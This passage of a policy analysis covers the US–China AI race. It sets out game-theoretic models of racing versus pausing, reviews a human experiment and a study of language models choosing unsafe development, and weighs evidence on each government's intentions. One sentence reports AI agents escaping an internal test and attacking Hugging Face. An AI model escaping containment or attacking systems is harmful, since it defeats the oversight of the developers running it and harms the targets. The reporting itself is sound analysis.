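A smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier, and there are reasons to doubt that the advantage is close to 1. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists a decisive strategic advantage among the assumptions behind the case for racing, and argues that losing would be much less frightening without it. Rendall and colleagues report fears that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts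 even if a superintelligence directed them. Other analysts expect spies to steal any advantage quickly. An adviser who can show that a state would survive coming second makes restraint easier, even if nobody's view of the danger changes.

With a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. If the follower pauses, racing would raise the leader's chance only to 97% while adding a 15% risk of catastrophe, so the leader prefers to pause. The follower would gain more from racing, which would raise its chance from 12% to 38% if the leader pauses.

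When C is between 1.35 and 3.6, the leader therefore pauses and the follower races, a world Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Both pause only when C is above 3.6. When C is below 1.35, both race, but the leader would stop if the follower did. In that case a penalty or reward has to change only the follower's payoffs, and the leader needs reassurance that the follower has stopped.

Once the gap exceeds about 0.13, no value of C puts the two states in a trust dilemma. A clear lead can thus make the leader more willing to be cautious and the follower less willing to join it.

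### How far the model can be trusted

The word "pause" is misleading in Roussel and colleagues' model, because it effectively means slow and perfectly safe development. They present their result as a case for a moratorium, but a state that pauses can still build superintelligence first. Between equal states, it has an 18% chance of doing so even if its rival races. If both pause, one of them still builds it safely.

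If restraint meant a complete stop, a lone racer would be certain to win. Suppose also that both states value a world without superintelligence exactly halfway between winning and coming second. With W at 1, mutual restraint then becomes stable at a C of 2.3 instead of 1.6. If they badly want the benefits of superintelligence and value a world without it at only 0.2, the threshold rises to 4.3.

Safe Harmony would disappear. A state that stopped while its rival raced would still face the same 15% risk from the rival's system and would have given up any chance of winning, so no value of C would make stopping worthwhile. The model is therefore much better evidence that states might agree to develop superintelligence slowly than that either would stop alone.

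The 15% risk is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including the 2023 survey of AI experts, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10% or more. Those surveys covered AI in general and did not compare a race with careful development. If racing carries a 5% risk instead, equal states are in a prisoner's dilemma up to a C of 2.9, and above 5.2 each pauses regardless of what the other does. The range in which trust matters narrows at both ends because, in this model, a state that takes less risk also gains less speed.

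Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas one of the two states always builds it, so σ measures uncertainty about who will win. A government that doubts whether superintelligence is possible may behave in ways the model doesn't cover. The capability gap has no natural unit, so an adviser would do better to discuss the leader's chance of winning, which officials can argue about, than whether the gap is 0.1 or 0.2.

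In the model, states also make this choice only once, and the contest ends as soon as one of them succeeds. Real governments can watch each other and change course. In a repeated version of their own game, Abraham and colleagues find that good returns from careful work along the way can help sustain restraint. A losing state might also go on to build its own superintelligence, perhaps less safely, which would make a safe win less valuable than it is in the model.

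### When the two governments disagree about the danger

In both models, the two governments share the same estimate of the danger, although Abraham and colleagues recognise that real governments may interpret the same information differently. This matters for an adviser because a government acts on the cost it believes in. Suppose two equal states face the conditions in the first row of the table, but one believes that C is 3 and the other that it is 1. The first will pause only if the second does, and the second will race regardless, so both race. Inspections would not help, because the first state's doubts about its rival are correct. To secure a pause, the first state would have to change its rival's payoffs or persuade its rival that the danger is greater.

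Roussel and colleagues argue that governments now take the danger more seriously than they used to. More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 open letter for a pause, and later that year 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. Several governments then set up AI safety institutes. These events are reasonable evidence that officials see a risk, but not of how a leader would weigh it against coming second to a rival. Leaders also have to win contests at home. Roussel and colleagues give the example of American presidential elections, which are held every four years and may reward decisions that are bad for the country in the long run.

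An adviser can ask, for each state separately, whether it would race if it were certain that the other was holding back. If neither would, verification may be enough to keep them from racing. If either would, preventing a race also requires a penalty or reward large enough to change that state's choice. Verification is still necessary in that case, because a penalty won't deter a government that expects nobody to notice its breach.

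## What race models and experiments show about cutting corners on safety

A developer in a race repeatedly decides whether to skip a test or shorten a review, and it can usually see some of what its rivals are doing. Economists and political scientists have modelled these decisions for more than a decade, and researchers have recently run experiments in which paid volunteers make them.

### How the prize tempts competitors to skimp

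Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

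A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much ability matters compared with corner-cutting. If µ is 2, the gap in ability between the best and worst possible teams is twice the advantage a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

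Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε (epsilon), there are two effects:

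- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/µ.
- If it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/n.

The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(e × n). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n. With µ and e both at 1, two teams run a 50% risk and five teams run an 80% risk. Each team is less likely to win when there are five, so it has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe. If two teams halve their enmity, e, to 0.5, the risk falls to zero.

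Knowledge of capabilities makes this race more dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster that the formulas give for two teams.

| Importance of ability and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 3, e = 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner takes risks only if both teams are weak. When each team also knows the other's capability, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind. If ability matters a great deal, two teams are less likely to both be weak than to be evenly matched, so full knowledge is worse in the second row. With less enmity, as in the third row, full knowledge can be better than each team knowing only its own capability.

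Extra teams usually increase the danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because the best of several teams is unlikely to be weak. With the importance of capability (µ) at 5 and enmity between teams (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Armstrong and colleagues still suggest encouraging teams to merge, and reducing enmity by building trust and sharing discoveries.

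### When knowledge of a rival is dangerous

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state's chance of winning follows the same curve as in Roussel and colleagues' model, and it rises more steeply with a lead in score when "decisiveness", m (1/σ in their notation), is higher. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 55% chance of winning if m is 2 and a 99% chance if m is 50. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because when decisiveness is low, a small lead probably won't settle the race, so a state has little reason to give up safety for one.

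Decisiveness also determines whether states are safer when they know each other's capabilities. If two states discover a wide gap, both cut fewer corners, because the laggard can't catch up and the leader needn't hurry, but if they discover they are close, both cut more corners to get ahead. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. The warning in *Racing to the Precipice* therefore applies mainly to bitter, close contests that a small advantage would settle.

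The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can lead a rival to speed up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the United States would think itself too far behind to compete. The Americans couldn't check his claim, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles, while the Soviet Union had four.

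The atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could predict fairly accurately how long the work would take, and they spent heavily to speed it up. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it. The model also leaves out war, which was the main danger of the missile race.

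They also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Each state then bears less of the harm from its own recklessness and gains less from its own caution. If enmity is total and both states' conduct matters equally, each may choose a safety level only half as high as it would if only the winner's conduct mattered. This version fits AI better, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal test of the kind a trailing company could run as easily as a leading one.

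*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when hostility is moderate or the trailing state is fairly weak, that state deploys a risky technology only if it draws level with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of that research, a wide gap between the states lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high.

### Keeping up restraint over time

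In January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies could pause without such an agreement.

In one model, two firms develop AI at the same steady speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. The chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises as the leading firm's technology advances. The danger comes from developing AI rather than using it, so once both firms stop, they keep their profits and face no further risk.

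Suppose, using invented figures, that each month of development raises a firm's own profits by 4% and lowers its rival's by 3%. If both firms continue, each gains about 1% a month. The monthly risk of disaster starts near zero and climbs. If the firms could make a binding agreement, they would stop when the risk reached 1% a month, because after that the danger would outweigh their joint gain. Without an agreement, they continue until it reaches 4%, because until then each would rather go on even if the other stopped.

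Beyond 4%, the contest becomes a trust dilemma, in which each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each firm can see instantly when the other stops, the race ends, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and have no reason to continue alone.

This reasoning can break down if a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is very long, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. If the delay is short, the race eventually stops in every equilibrium, but the firms go somewhat too far because each waits for the other to stop first.

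Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. With little trust, the firms race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or never stop. With a lot of trust, two rational firms almost certainly stop. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can make matters worse, because a firm loses less by waiting for proof before it stops. Stopping early becomes worthwhile again only when detection is fast enough.

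In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second model, examines that idea. Firms can now slow down, pause and restart, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. The danger depends on how far the best AI is ahead of safety research, so it continues during a pause until safety research catches up. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger ended when development stopped.

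For example, suppose two firms at the edge of safety would each increase their profits by 10% a year at full speed, but safety research moves at half that speed. If they slow to match it, their profits grow by 5% a year. Racing is then worse for both if it brings a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year.

Each firm could still be tempted to pull ahead alone, but in the equilibrium that sustains pacing, a firm that falls behind races until it catches up, so a rival's lead is temporary. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is low, only racing is stable. In a middle range, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. When the danger is high, pacing is stable but racing forever is not.

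Faster safety research and more patient firms both make pacing easier, but a race is still possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI development. Pacing becomes harder when firms can hide their internal models for a while, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Both papers are recent and theoretical, and neither uses data. They assume that firms know exactly how dangerous each level of technology is, but nobody knows this about real AI. The second model also assumes that a firm that pauses can't speed up safety research by moving its engineers to it, so the model may understate the benefit of pausing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might apply to the United States and China as well as to companies.

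### Short races and long races

In those two models, the firms' choices determine how long the race lasts. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) fixes the length in advance and finds that regulation helps in some races and does harm in others. Each player develops AI safely, develops it unsafely, or starts safely and then copies the other player. Unsafe players move faster but may suffer a setback that destroys their gains. Over time, players imitate those who earn more.

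In a short race, the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way. Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. If everyone works unsafely, the prize arrives sooner and is worth 1.5 times as much per unit of time, but only if no setback occurs. With a 60% risk of a setback, its expected value is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, compared with 1 if everyone works safely. The players as a group should prefer safety whenever the risk is above 33%.

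Players may still not choose safety. A safe player wins half the prize against another safe player and nothing against an unsafe one, a total of 0.5. An unsafe player wins the whole prize against a safe player and half against another unsafe one, so at a 60% risk its total is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. Other players copy the unsafe one, so unsafe work spreads. Safe players do better only when the risk is above 78%. Regulation makes the players better off when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Below 33% it slows them down for too little benefit, and above 78% they choose safety without it.

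In a long race, steady earnings matter more than a distant prize, so at the same 60% risk, safe players and those who copy their rivals become the most common. Han and colleagues also find long races in which players are too cautious and would benefit from being encouraged to take risks. If advanced AI could arrive in 2027, the short-race results are more relevant, while a race that lasts until 2047 might need less regulation.

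The percentages are a poor guide for a regulator because they reflect only the players' own gains and losses. A start-up may reasonably accept a 30% chance of bankruptcy to move faster. Accepting that risk would be absurd if the setback also killed bystanders, so a regulator should step in at a much lower risk.

### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Between June 2024 and July 2025 they recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants were 28 years old on average, and 44% were from South Africa.

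Each participant represented a company racing against one other company. In every round, both participants chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

| Choice | Progress | Points if the rival chooses Safe | Points if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 step | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 steps | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, there was a 20% chance that it would end, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split it. A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

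If two players always choose Safe over nine rounds, each earns 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the split prize, for a total of 59. If both always choose Unsafe, each earns 18 points from the rounds and the same 50, but may lose all 68. Each player's expected score is then 68 × (1 − risk), which is more than 59 only if the risk is below about 13%.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe |
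|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, recklessness is better for each player individually and for both together. At 60% and 90%, two players who must stick to one choice are in a trust dilemma, because neither gains by being reckless if the other is safe, or by being safe if the other is reckless.

However, the participants could switch between Safe and Unsafe, so they could win without taking the maximum risk. Someone who chooses Unsafe once, against a rival who always chooses Safe, wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, this adds a risk of less than 7% and earns about 103 points on average. With a maximum risk of 90%, it still earns about 99.

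Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected more caution at 90% than at 60%, but after the first round participants chose Unsafe 56.4% and 55.8% of the time. The loophole may be part of the reason, since one Unsafe choice carries little penalty at either level. They also expected participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

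The researchers added the 10% treatment later, after seeing the first results. Participants in it chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, a difference that is barely statistically significant, and not significant after controlling for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. South Africans also made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group.

The best-supported result is that players responded to each other. If both had chosen Safe in the previous round, a typical player might have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next. If the rival had chosen Unsafe, the estimates imply a chance of about 65%. People also tend to reciprocate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which makes this finding more credible. However, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it only after their predictions had failed.

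The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, players chose Unsafe more often the further behind they were, but this result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and is not significant in a closely related analysis (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimates suggest the opposite, that being further behind went with fewer Unsafe choices. An adviser who cited the experiment as proof that falling behind makes people reckless would be overstating its results.

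### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for humans. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 33%, but it chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

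Small changes to the instructions had large effects. When Pham and colleagues told models to play as someone with a strong appetite for risk instead of a weak one, Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. When they tested a different, small model's understanding of the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. A government that used language models to simulate a rival's decisions could therefore get results that reflect little more than how it worded its instructions.

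### Applying the results to governments

The experiment's players risked only their own earnings, whereas a loss of control would harm everyone. Shared danger gives a state more reason to want mutual restraint, but less reason to hold back alone. Suppose a setback wiped out both players' points, and its chance depended only on how the winner had behaved. Against a reckless rival, a player who always chose Safe would expect 5.4 × (1 − risk) points, while one who was also reckless would expect 68 × (1 − risk). Recklessness would be the better reply at any risk below 100%. In the original game, always choosing Safe becomes the better reply once the risk passes 92%.

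Losing was also safer in the experiment than it would be for a state, which would still be in danger if a rival built an uncontrolled superintelligence first. Losers in the experiment faced no setback, so at the 90% maximum, a player whose rival always chose Unsafe did best by choosing Safe once and then copying the rival, finishing half a step behind. This earned 16.6 points over nine rounds, compared with 6.8 for choosing Unsafe from the start.

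We can't use the experiment's percentages to predict how often the US or Chinese government would cut corners. The volunteers made each decision alone, within two minutes, for a prize of £2. Governments have advisers, intelligence services and months to think, but they also have to satisfy voters and generals, and they see a rival's safety work far less clearly than the volunteers saw each other's choices. Most AI developers are companies, so a government usually affects corner-cutting through its laws and contracts.

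The tendency to match a rival's recklessness is more likely to carry over to governments, since they have reacted to rivals in similar ways. The United States built up its missile force in response to a Soviet lead that did not exist. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Before any rival announces a breakthrough, a legislature could guard against this by setting minimum testing periods for new models and requiring officials to publish their reasons if they shorten one.

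## Judging whether there is a race and choosing how to describe it

Before a government speeds up to match a rival, it needs to know whether the rival is racing. People who say that the United States and China are in an "AI race" may mean that companies are competing for customers, that militaries are competing to use AI, that governments are competing to spread AI through their economies, or that governments are trying to reach superintelligence first. The first three contests can continue for decades and have several winners. Only the contest for superintelligence has a finish line, after which the loser might never catch up.

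### Evidence for each kind of race

| Claim | What would show it | What people could mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry in markets | Firms from both countries selling similar products to the same customers | Politicians' talk of "winning" |
| Rivalry in military uses | Defence budgets, contracts and doctrine | Civilian research that an army might one day use |
| A contest to spread AI | Adoption targets, public purchasing and export deals | Spending on larger models |
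| A contest to reach superintelligence | State money for frontier training, pooled chips, secrecy about research | Chip controls and private data centres |

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a state races to AGI if its main aim in frontier AI is to reach AGI before others. Because this definition depends on motive, the best evidence of racing is conduct that would make little sense without that aim. A state that only wanted better weapons and a larger economy might still restrict chip sales and welcome new data centres, but it would have much less reason to gather its scarce chips into one national project.

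### What the United States is doing

The first three kinds of rivalry are easy to document. American and Chinese firms sell competing models, and the US Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

The clearest official call for a race to AGI is still the congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project. But the commission only advises Congress, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in cutting-edge AI systems.

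The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" on its cover, and its first line declares a race for "global dominance". Most of its measures belong to the contest to spread AI. They include removing regulations, speeding up data centre construction and buying more AI for government. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Transformer reported that another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed talk of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that events had more or less disproved.

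The administration has also let Nvidia sell China some advanced chips. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that resumed sales of the H20 chip angered national security experts, and the government later licensed sales of the more powerful H200. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

In September 2026 Trump insisted that "we are leading China, and all others". At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, VOA reported. He was using "superintelligence" in his administration's looser sense, so the remark shows hostility to regulating AI in general but is little evidence of whether he wants to build a system far beyond human ability.

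Some of President Biden's officials thought in terms of a race to AGI. According to Transformer, after the release of ChatGPT in 2022 many people in Washington came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to the first country to have it. Axios reporters who had spoken privately to senior officials wrote that every move was meant to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch".

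The behavior of American companies is much better evidence of a race to superintelligence than the behavior of the government. In a 2026 paper for the Hoover Institution, Niall Ferguson describes two "barely controlled" races, one among about five companies and one between the superpowers. A government that removes obstacles for the companies may speed up AI development as much as if it had decided to race, and officials in Beijing may not see the difference.

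### What China is doing

American fears of losing an AI race to China began with a 2017 Chinese plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. China's later plans are mostly about using AI. Its AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of national strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change. The five-year plan released in March 2026 includes a cautious promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That phrase may sound more ambitious in English than in Chinese, because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

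Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Transformer argues that these companies invest a fraction of what Western laboratories spend. For example, Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. That comparison understates China's resources, since Alibaba announced a plan in 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also cites a trillion-yuan investment announced by the Bank of China. However, investment on this scale could support any of the four contests.

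The strongest evidence that the Chinese state is not racing to build advanced AI is that the government has made no concerted move to centralise compute. It could hardly mount a serious national effort without doing so, and moving so many chips would be difficult to hide.

This may reflect a lack of means as much as a lack of desire. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, points out that Chinese laboratories have too few advanced chips and too little capital to commit fully to scaling up. If they had more of both, the government might choose differently. There are also early signs of secrecy. Reuters has reported that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, whereas Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had cited the free movement of researchers between countries as one reason to think that no AGI race had begun.

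How China would respond to a proposal to slow down is harder to judge, because the evidence is mainly diplomatic. China has published an action plan for global AI governance, which Hine, in *AI’s Great Power Paradox*, interprets as a challenge to the United States to take part or look obstructive. In November 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. No written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither step would slow Chinese developers, and a government that is behind has an obvious interest in rules that restrain the country ahead. Both steps are evidence that China is willing to talk, but much weaker evidence that it would stop.

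Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* offers a bleaker description, in which both governments know that AGI is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. China's published plans give little support to that account of its leaders. On the public evidence up to early December 2026, the two countries are competing in markets, military uses and the spread of AI, and several companies are trying to reach superintelligence, but neither government is clearly racing to reach it first.

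### Who promotes the story of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has done the most detailed work on how the idea of an AI race spread. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He does not deny that the two countries compete in other ways.

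In 2026 he and three colleagues traced how technology firms had used the story, and one of them summarised the findings for Transformer. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies like facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that SB 1047, the state bill on catastrophic harms, would "let China take the lead on AI". In its submission on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

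Firms have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip sales so that China cannot build powerful AI first, while Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. An official who has decided that America must win therefore still has to work out whether selling the chips would help.

A financial interest in a claim doesn't make it false, and the article accepts that some advocates are sincere. Its examples show who used the race argument, but lawmakers may have had other reasons for their decisions. Critics of the race story have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded two of the research organisations the article credits with shaping Biden's policy.

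### Four ways to frame relations

Officials need some short description of the relationship with a rival, and the description makes certain policies look natural.

Aschenbrenner, Trump and Senator Ted Cruz are among those who see a race to be won. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts that Cruz said America should "outrace" China in innovation and not "saddle" developers with European-style regulations. The frame favours light regulation, rapid construction of data centres and more military AI. It can mislead by treating the four contests as one, so that a rise in chip exports looks like progress towards a safe superintelligence. It also suggests that the danger ends once the race is won, although the winner could still lose control of what it had built.

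Rendall and colleagues are among the strongest advocates of treating advanced AI as a shared danger. They favour joint safety research and bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The shared-danger frame goes wrong if officials assume the other government sees the danger as they do. It can also distract them from real conflicts of interest, such as the dispute over Taiwan.

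Under managed competition, rivals expect to remain so but try to keep the contest from ending in disaster. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that each great power deter the others from a bid for dominance, and also warns that AI could help rogue actors carry out cyberattacks or engineer viruses. The proposal is modelled on nuclear deterrence, and this can make the frame misleading. Inspectors can count missiles, but AI capabilities are difficult to measure and keep changing, so two governments may believe they have a stable balance when they do not.

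The fourth frame treats AI as a matter for ordinary trade and technology policy. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with electricity fits it well. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) made a similar comparison and predicted many separate contests instead of one between two powers. The frame favours competition law, technical standards, product safety rules and export licences for particular goods, and it suits most of what the two governments are now doing. But a trade official may treat a frontier developer as just another exporter and miss dangers in its internal tests. Some of the support for the frame is also dated. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) published doubts that incremental advances in current methods could ever match the breadth of human intelligence. Those doubts may still prove right, but AI agents have since begun to complete some tasks that take people days.

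People move easily between these frames. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Within three months he had co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*. In November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he wrote that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

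A government can also use more than one frame at once. It could handle chip sales and technical standards as trade policy, treat military AI as managed competition, and talk to its rival about loss of control as a shared danger. But leaders prefer one message, and a president who promises voters victory will find it awkward to ask the other side for help.

### Whether talk of a race can start one

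In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of talking about an AI race from the risks of an actual race. They warned that these risks could include cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict, and they looked for ways of describing AI that would encourage collaboration.

Talk of a race could become self-fulfilling. If American leaders announce that they intend to dominate AI, Chinese officials may conclude that the United States will not hold back, and those who favour caution may lose the argument in Beijing. China would then speed up, which would seem to confirm that there is a race. This is most plausible in a trust dilemma, since in a prisoner's dilemma both countries would race whatever anyone said.

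There is little evidence for the most important step. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it describes the effect that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument predicts. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" between American technology controls and Chinese retaliation, but in that case China is responding to actions as well as words.

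Repetition can make the case look stronger than it is. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) repeats the warning, citing Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a similar warning from a 2026 collection of essays. None of this is independent evidence that race talk has changed Chinese policy.

The historical evidence is better. Khrushchev's false boasts about missile production helped to start a real American build-up, so words alone can sometimes speed up a rival. But talk of racing to AGI has been common in Washington for several years, and China's government still shows few signs of joining in. Talk may therefore speed up a rival only in combination with other causes, such as a sudden American breakthrough. A researcher could test the mechanism by checking whether Chinese officials cite American statements when they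 ask for money or weaken safety rules.

The effect on American regulation is easier to see. Cruz explicitly cited the race to argue for lighter rules, and the Action Plan discouraged state AI laws on the grounds that the US had to win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds that race language has also reduced international initiatives to unenforceable statements of principle.

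### The case for trying to win

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the case for racing. AGI must be feasible soon. It must give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to dominate everyone else. A country's security must depend on who gets that advantage. And a rival must already be racing or be likely to start.

The last assumption explains why evidence about China's present plans doesn't refute Aschenbrenner. He predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize the importance of AGI later, so a lack of urgency now is consistent with his argument. He also thought racing could make AI safer, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, the United States could use part of its lead to work on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, and then negotiate an international safety regime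 from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues answer that the United States might never reach that position, because at most one country can win and nobody can guarantee which. Someone who favours racing can reply that holding back lowers a country's chances further, which is true if the rival races regardless. But if the rival would otherwise have stayed out, the United States creates the danger of being overtaken when it starts the race.

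The second danger Rendall and colleagues describe is war. In a race, armed forces would automate more decisions and have less time for judgement in a crisis. Neither side could measure the other's AI well, so each might expect to win a war. A state that saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Rendall and colleagues concede that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that China and the United States would hesitate to attack a nuclear power's data centres. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think an attack would be most likely if a rival's systems were visibly improving themselves. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will watch American AI closely, so an American project could not count on surprise.

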